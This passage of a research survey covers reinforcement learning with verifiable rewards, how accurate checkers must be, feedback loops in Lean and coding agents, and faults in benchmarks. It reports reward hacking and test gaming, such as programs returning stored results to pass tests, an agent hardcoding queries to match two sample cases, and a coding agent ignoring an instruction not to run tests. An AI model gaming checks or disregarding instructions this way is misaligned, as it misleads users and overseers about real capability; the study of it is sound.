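Hu and colleagues conclude that training transfers between tasks with similar patterns of reasoning. Mathematics and code both proceed by fixed logical steps, while legal and medical questions vary more and need more judgement. This conclusion doesn't explain why training on other subjects improved mathematics but not those subjects themselves. A simpler possibility is that the model lacked the knowledge those subjects require. A model this small has stored little law or medicine, and the researchers had removed fact-recall questions from the training set, so the training could hardly have taught it the missing facts.

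Cheng and colleagues also found that the benefit of training depends on the area being tested. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one area at a time. Performance on mathematics, code and science improved after training on almost any area, while performance on logic, simulation and tables improved substantially only after training on the same kind of problem. The researchers explain that the first three are common in pretraining text, so a little training of any kind brings out abilities the model already has. They didn't test law or medicine.

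### Separating the problems from the reward

Most comparisons between RLVR and training on human preferences change both the prompts and the reward. RLVR uses mathematics problems and a checker, while preference training uses ordinary conversation and a reward model. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately.

They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, on 5,000 prompts each, keeping the optimization method and almost all other settings the same. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web (mostly about science and engineering) or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from either a checker or a reward model that was never given a correct answer.

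| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions, checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

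Training on chat improved performance in mathematics almost exactly as much as training on mathematics did. The scores on MATH500 were 79.2 and 79.8, a difference of three problems out of 500. In conversation, the model trained on chat scored 61.2, while the one trained on checked mathematics scored 29.9. The pattern was the same with an 8-billion-parameter base model and with two smaller reward models.

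This result fits poorly with the simple version of Wei's and Karpathy's thesis, that models are good at mathematics because a program can check the answers. If that were so, removing the program should remove most of the improvement, but here it removed almost none. The gain didn't come from tidier formatting either, since reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to 20.0% after training on chat.

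Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may detect correct answers and good reasoning without an answer key. Pretraining probably matters too. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts produced more than half of the total gain on MATH500, raising the score to 76.4, so much of the ability was presumably already present. Conversation scores kept rising as the researchers added prompts, from 34.8 with 1,000 to 61.2 with 5,000.

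The experiment doesn't show that checkers are unnecessary. Training on checked mathematics gave the best single-stage score in the table on the AIME, the hardest of these mathematics tests. Each run took only about three hours on eight processors. At that scale, any sensible reward may bring out existing ability equally well, but much longer training on harder problems may need a checker that a model can't easily fool.

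The conversation scores also have limits. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge, itself a language model, prefers a model's answer to a reference answer, after adjusting for length. When the researchers replaced the judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model trained on chat still led, but its score fell from 61.2 to 21.9, compared with 8.9 for the model trained on checked mathematics. A judge's preference also doesn't show that the answers are accurate. None of the tests covered law or medicine, so a higher conversation score doesn't mean a model would cite the right statute.

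The transfer experiments thus do not support a simple ranking of domains by checkability. Models improve at mathematics and code after many kinds of training, but nobody has shown the same for law or medicine. Yin and colleagues may have found more transfer than Hu and colleagues partly because conversation depends less on obscure facts, and partly because Yin and colleagues' starting model had more room to improve, since it had not yet learned to answer as an assistant.

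### How accurate the checker has to be

Training with an automatic checker doesn't always require an accurate answer key. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct answers in the key with the wrong answer the model gave most often. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science when up to 70% of the key was wrong. Llama models did clearly worse once half the key was wrong, and so did a Qwen model on graph puzzles.

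They also trained models on only eight problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 30 points on MATH-500 over about 300 training steps. Llama 3.2 3B gained 11 points and was already getting nearly all the available reward after 55 steps, which suggests that it memorized the answers. A larger Qwen model gained 21 points on MATH-500 after training on eight graph puzzles, though it can't have learned much mathematics from them.

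The difference came mainly from what the models had learned earlier. Developers had trained the Qwen mathematics models on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. When Rahman and colleagues trained a Llama model on 52 billion tokens of such text, and then on examples with explicit reasoning, it too learned from eight problems and from an answer key that was 70% wrong. Examples that contained only final solutions didn't have this effect in most tests.

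Checkability and pretraining are hard to separate when comparing domains. Mathematics has both plentiful, clean text and good checkers, and pretraining on the text makes training with the checkers more effective. A new checker for Saudi data protection law might do little for a model that has barely learned that law. In a well-documented field such as general medicine, experts might not need a perfect answer key to improve a model.

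### Passing the checker without doing the task

A checker tests only part of what its developers want. If a test suite runs a sorting function on ten lists, a program can pass by recognizing those lists and returning stored results. Suppose that two of eight programs pass, one because it sorts correctly and the other because it returns stored results. Both get an advantage of +1.73, so training makes both kinds of program more probable.

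RLVR trains a model to produce consistently whatever the checker accepts, including tricks that pass without solving the problem. Difficult tasks are the most vulnerable because the model rarely finds a real solution to them. If it solves a problem honestly on 1% of tries and finds a trick on 10%, training will reinforce the trick ten times as often. The model may end up passing the tests almost every time but almost never doing what users need.

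In mathematics, the simplest way for a model to earn a reward without sound reasoning is to guess the right answer. Wen and colleagues argue that training still favours sound reasoning if it reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose half of a model's answers use sound reasoning and are right 90% of the time, while the other half are right 10% of the time. The average advantage is then +0.8 for sound reasoning and −0.8 for unsound reasoning. If the question has only two possible answers, unsound reasoning may be right half the time, and the averages shrink to about +0.44 and −0.44. Training on a yes-or-no legal question would therefore reinforce sound reasoning only about half as strongly, even if the answer key were perfect.

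Rahman and colleagues saw this weakness in their Llama model, which often reached the right answer in mathematics through steps that didn't support it. The model also did worse on new problems than its training reward suggested. Its answers were more varied than Qwen's, but that variety didn't guarantee that it was learning to reason.

Without an answer key, developers can reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers or for being confident. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, majority voting helped only the models specialized in mathematics. One of the other models improved at first, then collapsed as it learned to maximize agreement by giving the same answer every time. Rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting.

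A different problem is that training rewards wrong answers when the answer key contains mistakes. Cheng and colleagues removed problems on which a weak model matched the answer key more often than a strong one, because in many of these the key was wrong. They suspect that the weak model had memorized the same errors in earlier training, and rewarding it would have strengthened them.

Reward models can also give answers higher scores for the wrong reasons, such as length. Yin and colleagues trained models with a reward model, and these models wrote longer answers as the prompts became more open-ended. But length and formatting didn't explain their advantage. On Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended answers, the model trained on chat still led by 77.0 to 62.8 after a correction for both.

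Proof checkers are much harder to exploit than test suites, which can miss errors on any input that nobody thought to include. But a proof checker can't determine whether a proof is of the intended theorem. If someone translates a conjecture into Lean incorrectly, a model can be rewarded for proving a much easier statement. People still have to read the statement and its definitions, though these are far shorter than the proof.

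## Running the work and seeing the result

A checker can also help after training, while a model works on a user's problem. It exposes mistakes in the answer the model is about to give, but no longer changes the model's parameters.

A domain can have many ways to check a model's answers during training but none when people use the model. An answer key is enough to train a model on bar exam questions or competition mathematics, but nobody has a key to a client's question or an unsolved problem. Compilers, proof checkers and test suites, by contrast, can check work that nobody has done before.

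### From draft to accepted answer

A model that can run its work usually goes through a loop:

1. It drafts a program or a proof.
2. A tool runs or checks the draft.
3. If the check fails, the model reads the output, such as an error message with a line number or an input that made the program crash.
4. It revises the draft and tries again.
5. It stops when the check passes, or when it runs out of time or attempts.

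*Fix, Not Just Resample* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in Lean. To prove that n + 0 = n, a model tries to rewrite the equation using the rule that numbers can be added in either order. Lean rejects the step and returns a message about the failed rewrite. The model then uses the rule that adding zero changes nothing, which finishes the proof.

The check filters out bad drafts, and the message gives the model information it can use in the next one. If the model instead starts from scratch without using the message, which researchers call resampling, it benefits only from the filtering.

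### How far to trust an accepted answer

Suppose each try is right with probability p, and the checker accepts a right answer with probability s and a wrong one with probability f. A try is right and accepted with probability ps, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.6, a model that makes 1,000 tries gets 600 right and 400 wrong. If s = 0.95, the checker accepts 570 of the right answers, and the result depends on how many wrong ones it lets through:

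| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.95, f = 0.05 | 570 | 20 | 97% |
| s = 0.95, f = 0.5 | 570 | 200 | 74% |
| Accepts everything | 600 | 400 | 60% |

The checker multiplies the odds of being right, p/(1 − p), by s/f. For the checker in the first row, s/f is 19. If the model gets a task right only 10% of the time, 68% of the answers this checker accepts are right, so even a good checker leaves many errors where the model is weak. If f is zero, every accepted answer is right, however small p is. Lean comes very close to f = 0 once people have agreed on the formal statement, which is why one success was enough for the Riemann hypothesis.

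More tries don't raise the share of accepted answers that are right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that, for independent tries at one task, the chance of handing in a right answer equals this share multiplied by the chance that the checker accepts any of the tries. With the checker in the second row, that chance of handing in a right answer is 57% after one try and nearly 74% after four, and it never goes higher.

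### Weak tests and repeated tries

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed how this ceiling applies to programming. They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, whose tests miss many errors, and then ran the programs that passed on a much larger set of tests. One function that was supposed to pick the positive numbers out of a list also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

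The weaker a model was, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. For many models, even the accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first try, so no number of attempts would have let them match GPT-4o's accuracy.

Extra tries can do harm. Easy tasks pass within the first few attempts, so programs accepted later come mostly from hard tasks, where p is small and a larger share of accepted programs are wrong. In one comparison of four models, the best number of tries was at most five for every model when a wrong program was counted as four times as bad as a right one was good. With that weighting, the 74% checker above does more harm than good, because the average value of an accepted answer is 0.74 − 4 × 0.26, or −0.30.

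Iyengar reports a seemingly opposite result. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Both results can be true because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs, though those it does write are closer to correct and so pass more often. If the tests accept every correct program, a model that is right 10% of the time, with f = 1.5%, will have 88% of its accepted programs correct, while one that is right 90% of the time, with f = 31%, will have 97%. But the tests catch a smaller share of mistakes as models improve, so a value of f measured on an old model will be too low for a new one.

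Language models are also weak checkers. In Iyengar's data, a judge chosen at random from eight accepted 93% of right answers to MATH-500 problems and 51% of wrong ones, close to the second row of the table. Taking the majority of nine such votes didn't help, because the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, nine votes raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points. The answers came from Llama 3.1 70B, now an old model, and newer judges may well do better.

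### Proofs with and without error messages

The cleanest evidence that error messages help comes from formal proof. *OProver* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained to revise Lean proofs. Its developers tested it with and without revision after reading Lean's messages. The table gives pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 tries succeeds.

| Test | First drafts only | With revision |
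|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F (school olympiad problems) | 88.4% | 93.3% |
| ProverBench (olympiad and undergraduate) | 52.0% | 58.2% |
| ProofNet (undergraduate textbooks) | 25.8% | 33.2% |
| MathOlympiadBench (recent competitions) | 16.5% | 22.8% |
| PutnamBench (Putnam competition) | 7.0% | 11.3% |

This comparison favours revision, because a try with revision can include many drafts, so the developers also fixed the total number of drafts and varied how the model divided them between revisions and fresh starts. On four of the five tests, at all but the smallest totals, the model did best with up to 16 rounds of revision per try and fewer fresh starts. On PutnamBench, the hardest test, eight rounds beat sixteen by 11.3% to 10.7% with 256 drafts in total, perhaps because further revision rarely rescues a first draft that takes a hopeless approach.

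Deng and colleagues repaired individual steps during the search for a proof. With eight candidates for each step, one repair per failed candidate raised the share of theorems proved from 34.8% to 38.7%. Repairs take time, but with the same limit of 600 seconds per theorem, the gain was still 2.8 percentage points. The first repair accounted for 84 to 96% of the gain from three repairs.

However, the repair model fixed only 6.2% of nearly 90,000 rejected steps. It fixed 14.6% of steps that had simply made no progress, but only 1.8% of type mismatches, which usually call for a different strategy. The repair model was also larger than the model that proposed the steps, so some of the gain may come from a second, larger model attempting the step rather than from the messages. The experiment did not test the repair model without them.

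Other work suggests that the messages do have a real effect. *Compile to Compress* (2026) found that, for most problems, revised proofs differed statistically from fresh ones, which suggests that revision produces proofs a model would be unlikely to write from scratch. In *ShannonProver* (2026), on cryptography proofs, more detailed information about the state of a proof mainly made errors easier to recover from rather than less frequent. So a model can become much more reliable with a checker while making as many mistakes as before.

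Compiler messages even help systems write formal statements that mean what their author intended, which Lean can't check. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested how often systems translated 227 mathematical statements into Lean faithfully. The average rate across the four areas of mathematics, weighted by size, was about 29% without compiler feedback and 56% with it. The gain was largest in complex analysis, from 26% to 74%, though that area had only 19 statements. Presumably the feedback helps because a statement that doesn't compile can't be faithful.

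### Bug fixes with and without running the code

A careful comparison found that running code gave coding agents almost no benefit, although software is the domain where people would most expect it to help. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave three agents 200 reported bugs from real projects. In one condition, the agents could run code without limit. In another, the researchers told them not to run tests or project scripts, and didn't install the software that the projects depend on. The researchers then used hidden official tests to check whether each fix worked.

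| Agent and model | Bugs | Fixed without running code | Fixed with unlimited running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | SWE-bench Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | SWE-bench Verified | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-bench Lite | 7% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 13% | 14% |

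The two commercial agents gained 1.25 points on average, which is not statistically significant. With 100 bugs per row, a real gain of a few points could easily go undetected. Claude Code sometimes ignored the instruction. When the researchers blocked test commands outright on the Verified bugs, the gap was four points.

The agents' own tests were apparently the problem. Each agent failed to fix some bugs in both conditions. When it ran tests on these bugs after editing, the tests passed at least once in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in all cases for Codex, so f was close to 1 for these bugs. An agent that misunderstands a bug report will probably write tests based on the same misunderstanding. In Lean, by contrast, the program that produces the error messages also determines whether the proof is correct.

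Strong models may also need less feedback on small programs because they can predict what the code will do. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which a model works through simple Python programs step by step and predicts test results with over 98% precision and recall. Nobody could predict the behaviour of a large new program that way. In the Verified set, 62 of the 100 bugs needed a change in only one place, so the small effect of running code there is weak evidence about its effect when building a large program. Lin and colleagues found no sign that running code helped more with complicated fixes, but only 13 of the 100 bugs needed changes in four or more places.

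The weakest model did best with a budget of about one test run, fixing 14% of the Lite bugs and 17% of the Verified ones. With unlimited runs, test output filled the model's context window.

Feedback from a narrow check can also lead a model away from the task. In one example from *AgentSWE* (2026), Qwen3.6 had to build an agent that answers questions about databases, and it could test its work on two sample cases. Its average score on them rose from 38 to 99 over ten rounds. The finished program recognized phrases from the two cases and ran queries written specifically for them, though the final evaluation required different analyses of different databases.

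### Correction without outside feedback

When no checker exists, a model can still review its own work. Typically it answers a question, critiques its answer, and then uses the critique to write a new one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning this way and sometimes performed worse afterward.

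When a model reviews its own answers, its accuracy can stay the same or fall. For example, if a model is right 80% of the time, and its review fixes 20% of its wrong answers but spoils 5% of its right ones, it gains four percentage points and loses four. If it starts at 95%, the same review lowers its accuracy by almost four points. A loop with an outside checker largely avoids this loss, because the model stops as soon as an answer passes and rarely revises a right one.

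Finding the mistake seems to be much of the difficulty. *AhaPro* (2026) cites earlier work in which models corrected their reasoning better when told where the error was, which is information a compiler provides. It also mentions a method for training models to correct themselves with reinforcement learning, so the weakness in 2023 may not be permanent.

Reviews from 2026 remain cautious about self-correction. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) describes self-critique as brittle and useful mostly for large models that already reason well. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that small models became less accurate as their self-correction reasoning grew longer.

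How a model reviews the work matters a great deal. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) had a language model check solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, aiming to catch wrong solutions while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones. Simple voting, with 16 verdicts on each solution, caught none of 58 wrong solutions. At least two of the 100 correct solutions used to set the threshold were rejected all 16 times, so no threshold was strict enough.

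A second method had the model name specific errors and then vote 16 times on each one. It caught 45 of the 58 wrong solutions and rejected two of the 50 correct ones, which gives s = 0.96 and f = 0.22. For a model that is right 60% of the time, this check would raise the share of correct answers among those accepted to about 87%. The improvement requires no outside feedback, but it falls far short of what Lean provides.

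### Looking up the source

Software can look up the citations in a legal memo, though it can't run the memo as it can run code. It can also search for relevant documents and give them to the model before it answers, which is called retrieval. Both are only partial checks, because they can confirm that a case exists but not that it supports the claim.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They wrote or collected 202 legal queries and registered them publicly before testing, so that they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. People with legal training graded every response by hand. Another grader independently marked 48 of the responses and agreed with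 the original verdict 85% of the time.

A response counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | about 42% | 25% | about 1 in 3 |
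| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 1 in 6 |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered fewer of the queries, and the answers they gave were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Counting hallucinations as a share of only the queries without an accurate answer, which is closer to the hallucination rate defined earlier, changes the figures in the last column to roughly 49%, 57% and 22%. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an error.

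A citation check would not have caught many of the errors. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had decided. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the notable opinions of an invented judge, it offered a real case by a different judge. Lexis+ AI also stated an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had overruled, citing a real case that was still good law. These mistakes take longer to catch than an invented case because someone has to read the source.

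The researchers ran these tests between March and May 2024, so the error rates describe tools that are more than two years old. Scott (2025) reports in *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* that a newer test by the company Vals AI compared ChatGPT and three legal products with practising lawyers on 200 questions. All four tools scored higher than the lawyers on accuracy, but *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* notes that they struggled with questions about several jurisdictions or specific citations. *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part. The Stanford study had tested their tools, so the newer test doesn't replace its error rates.

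Checking that sources exist will probably help less as models improve. Suppose 60% of a model's citations are right, 30% are invented, and 10% are real but don't support the claim. Looking them up removes the invented ones and raises the share that are right to 86%. If a better model gets 80% right and invents none, the check removes nothing and the share stays at 80%. Claude Fable 5.1 is already roughly in this position on Thai law, where it invented no sections but still lost about a quarter of the marks.

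## How much of the gap the tests create

Scores partly reflect faults in the tests. An answer key can be wrong, a model may have seen the questions in training, and test makers may have removed the questions that models found easy. These faults are far more common in some domains than in others, so they distort comparisons between domains.

### Wrong answer keys

Take a model that is right on 95% of questions in two domains. In one, 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, and in the other, 20% are. The test marks a correct answer as a mistake whenever the key is wrong, so the model's score is about

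p × (1 − e),

where p is the share of questions it gets right and e is the share of wrong keys. The model scores 93% in one domain and 76% in the other, although it is equally good at both. (A model's mistake may occasionally match the key's, but that would add at most one point here.)

Errors in a test's answer key lower the scores of strong models the most. If 20% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time loses 19 points, while one that is right 30% of the time loses six.

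Audits of Humanity's Last Exam, the 2,500-question test behind HLE-Diamond, found error rates at the upper end of this range. In 2025 FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI systems for scientific research, compared the exam's chemistry and biology answers with published literature and found about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers fully. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later did its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

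A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026. Experts reviewed every question with help from language models. They passed 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some corrections affected only the worked solution, which doesn't influence a model's score, but others changed the answer. One question was about a technique in which one language model drafts words and another accepts or rejects them. The task was to say how often the drafts would be accepted if the two models were identical. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, on the grounds that computer chips round numbers in slightly different ways, but in theory the acceptance rate is exactly 100%.

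The table shows how four models' accuracy on the text-only questions changed. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer the experts had revised.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
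| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |

For most models, the gain on the whole exam was about a quarter of the gain on the changed questions. This implies that roughly a quarter of the text questions had a faulty statement or answer, which is close to FutureHouse's figure. The gains may be slightly inflated, because the auditors used models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, though experts made the final decisions.

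Wrong answer keys also make models look overconfident, because confident, correct answers count as errors. After correction, GPT-5.2's calibration error on the changed questions fell from 63 to 28.

Among the exam questions that failed the first check, answers were wrong about as often in mathematics (37%) as in biology and medicine (38%). For most of those in physics, engineering and the humanities, the auditors couldn't decide whether the answer was wrong. They tried to correct questions only in subjects where independent experts could reproduce an answer, so the audit can't show how many of the humanities answers are wrong. After correction, scores rose most in physics and in biology and medicine, and less in chemistry and computer science.

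### Cleaning up fifteen older tests

Easier tests have faulty questions too. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues gave several leading models samples from 15 popular benchmarks, then inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One removed question asked whether a baby in a photograph had socks on, but the photograph gave no way to tell. They called the revised versions "platinum" benchmarks, because a perfect score should be possible.

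| Kind of task | Questions removed | Share of models' errors that the benchmark caused |
|---|---|---|
| Logic (three tests) | 1.5% | 0 to 24% |
| Commonsense (one test) | 2.5% | 10% |
| Mathematics (six tests) | 6% | 5 to 93% |
| Tables (one test) | 13.5% | 75% |
| Reading comprehension (three tests) | 26% | 77 to 91% |
| Questions about images (one test) | 59% | Not calculated |

The logic tests were clean because a program had generated them. Reading questions often had more acceptable answers than the answer key listed. The range in mathematics is wide because models made almost no real mistakes on the simplest arithmetic, so nearly all the errors there came from faulty questions.

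The clean-up shrank the apparent gap between domains from 19 percentage points to four. On average, models originally missed 3.4% of questions on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and 22.5% on SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test. On the cleaned versions, they missed 1.9% and 6.0%. Vendrow and colleagues looked only at questions that some model had missed, so they may have removed a few that were fair but hard, and they will have overlooked faulty questions where every model's answer matched the key.

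Real weaknesses also became easier to see. One commonsense question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen. The models that accept images still got 2 to 12% of the cleaned image questions wrong. These error rates are out of date because they come from the leading models of January 2025, but the findings about faults in the benchmarks still hold.

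### Test suites that reject correct fixes

In software, the answer keys are test suites, which can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, which Lin and colleagues used to study the value of running code, consists of 500 reported bugs from open-source Python projects. Three engineers reviewed each one before the benchmark came out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

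In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, one suite imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description left out. For instance, one description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

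About 82 of the full 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty. If models could not pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the remaining 19% was a very poor measure of what models can't do in software. The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it provides little evidence about the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong fixes.

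### Questions seen in training

Some models passed problems that should have been nearly impossible, including 31 solved by GPT-5.2. In one case, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning and guessed roughly which version of the software had introduced it, which it could only have known from training.

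A test is contaminated when a model's training text included its questions or answers, so the model's score overstates its ability on new questions. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each SWE-bench problem to find out what they had memorized. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem, and in one case Gemini needed only the task's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

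Contamination also weakens Lin and colleagues' finding that running code hardly helped agents fix bugs, because a model that has memorized a fix can produce it without running any code. Half of their bugs came from SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5.2 was one of the models they used.

Public mathematics problems have the same weakness. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, showed models the first 80% of a problem and had them continue. A model that hasn't seen the problem should rarely be able to complete it and answer it correctly. Three Qwen models succeeded 58 to 60% of the time on MATH-500, an older set, but at most 3% of the time (one problem out of 30) on the 2025 AIME. A Llama model scored 3% on the older set and zero on the newer one.

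The AIME is also harder than MATH-500, and a good mathematician might guess how an easy problem ends and then solve it. This experiment therefore doesn't prove that Qwen models memorized 58% of MATH-500. But a control on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, makes memorization a more likely explanation. The largest Qwen model completed 23% of those questions word for word and the Llama model completed 20%, so the Qwen models aren't much better at completing questions in general.

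If Qwen models had already seen MATH-500, some of their gains on it from further training may come partly from recalling memorised answers more easily. This could apply to Rahman and colleagues' Qwen model, which gained 30 points after training on eight problems, and to Yin and colleagues' Qwen model, which improved as much from training on chat as from training on mathematics.

The way developers run a test can inflate mathematics scores too. Tu and colleagues reran the tests behind 14 published results from seven models, using the same conditions for all of them. The published scores were about two points higher on average than the rerun scores, but the differences ranged from 16 points higher to six points lower. Some of the published results used a different scoring method, so favorable settings don't explain all of the differences. On a test as small as the AIME, changing the random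 seed and sampling settings can move the score by three to five points.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Test makers often discard questions that current models can answer, because an easy test soon becomes useless. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) sent a question to human review only if leading models had failed it. People made about 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached review. Models' low scores when the exam came out were therefore partly by design.

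Keeping only the test questions that a model fails can hide a real difference between domains. If a model fails 5% of mathematics questions and 30% of law questions, it will score zero on the filtered questions in both. The test makers would have to write six times as many mathematics questions to find the same number of failures, but the scores don't reflect this.

Filtering can also create a difference, because a question with a wrong key looks exactly like one that is too hard. Consider a model that is right on 90% of questions in two domains, with 2% of keys wrong in one and 10% in the other:

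| | Domain with cleaner keys | Domain with worse keys |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures because the key is wrong | 20 | 100 |
| Failures because the model is wrong | 98 | 90 |
| Questions kept | 118 | 190 |
| Wrong keys among the questions kept | 17% | 53% |
| Highest score a perfect model could get | 83% | 47% |

An eight-point difference in the share of correct answer keys produces a 36-point difference in the highest possible score. Human reviewers will catch some of the wrong keys, but they can't catch most of them in a few minutes per question at this level of difficulty. The same effect appears in software, where 59% of the problems that o3 often failed were faulty, though those faulty problems made up only 16% of the whole benchmark.

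Filtering does less harm to comparisons between models, such as AA-Omniscience's rankings within a domain, as long as the test makers did not filter against one of the models.

### Answer format and the wording of the prompt

Exams in law and medicine often use multiple-choice questions, while mathematics contests usually ask for a number. This raises scores in law and medicine relative to mathematics, because guessing helps more on multiple-choice questions. If each question has four options, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest scores about 70%, since about a quarter of its guesses are right. On a mathematics contest like the AIME, guessing adds almost nothing, so a model that knows 60% of the answers scores about 60%.

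A strict format can also lower a score, because a program that compares text may reject "five" when the answer key has "5". *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a more forgiving scoring program raised one old model's score from 8% to 13% but made no difference to eight other models.

Know2Guess contains 1,200 questions from five domains. A fifth of them can't be answered, such as a question about who created a mural for an invented town hall. A model gets a point for correctly answering an answerable question or for saying it doesn't know the answer to an unanswerable one. Meng and colleagues call the share of questions that earn a point "reliability", but they ran each question only once per prompt, so the score doesn't measure consistency.

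Llama-3-8B scored between 0.28 and 0.44 on this measure, depending on the wording of the prompt. The lowest score came from a prompt that told the model to give its best guess if uncertain, which made it almost impossible to earn points on the unanswerable questions. A fairer comparison is between two prompts that made almost the same request and both allowed the model to abstain. It scored 0.35 with the standard prompt and 0.44 with a shorter version. With the shorter prompt, it abstained on 73% of the unanswerable questions instead of 11%, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 41% to 37%. The same change of prompt made no significant difference for Qwen2.5-3B.

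Nine points is more than the difference between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard. If researchers tune their prompts for mathematics but use a generic one for law, some of the gap between the two will come from the prompts.

Know2Guess also has a large gap between domains that may come from its format. Qwen3.5-9B, the best of the nine models, scored 0.72 in commonsense, 0.68 in science and only 0.25 in medicine. It abstained on 92% of unanswerable questions across all domains. If it did about as well in medicine, roughly 18 of its 25 points there came from abstaining, and it correctly answered less than a tenth of the answerable medical questions, which is worse than picking at random from four options.

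One published example suggests why. The question is which of "the following" does not occur in the liver of a chronic alcoholic, but no options are given. A commonsense example from the same benchmark includes five. If many medical questions lost their options when the researchers adapted them from a multiple-choice exam, the low score is a very poor measure of the model's medical knowledge.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

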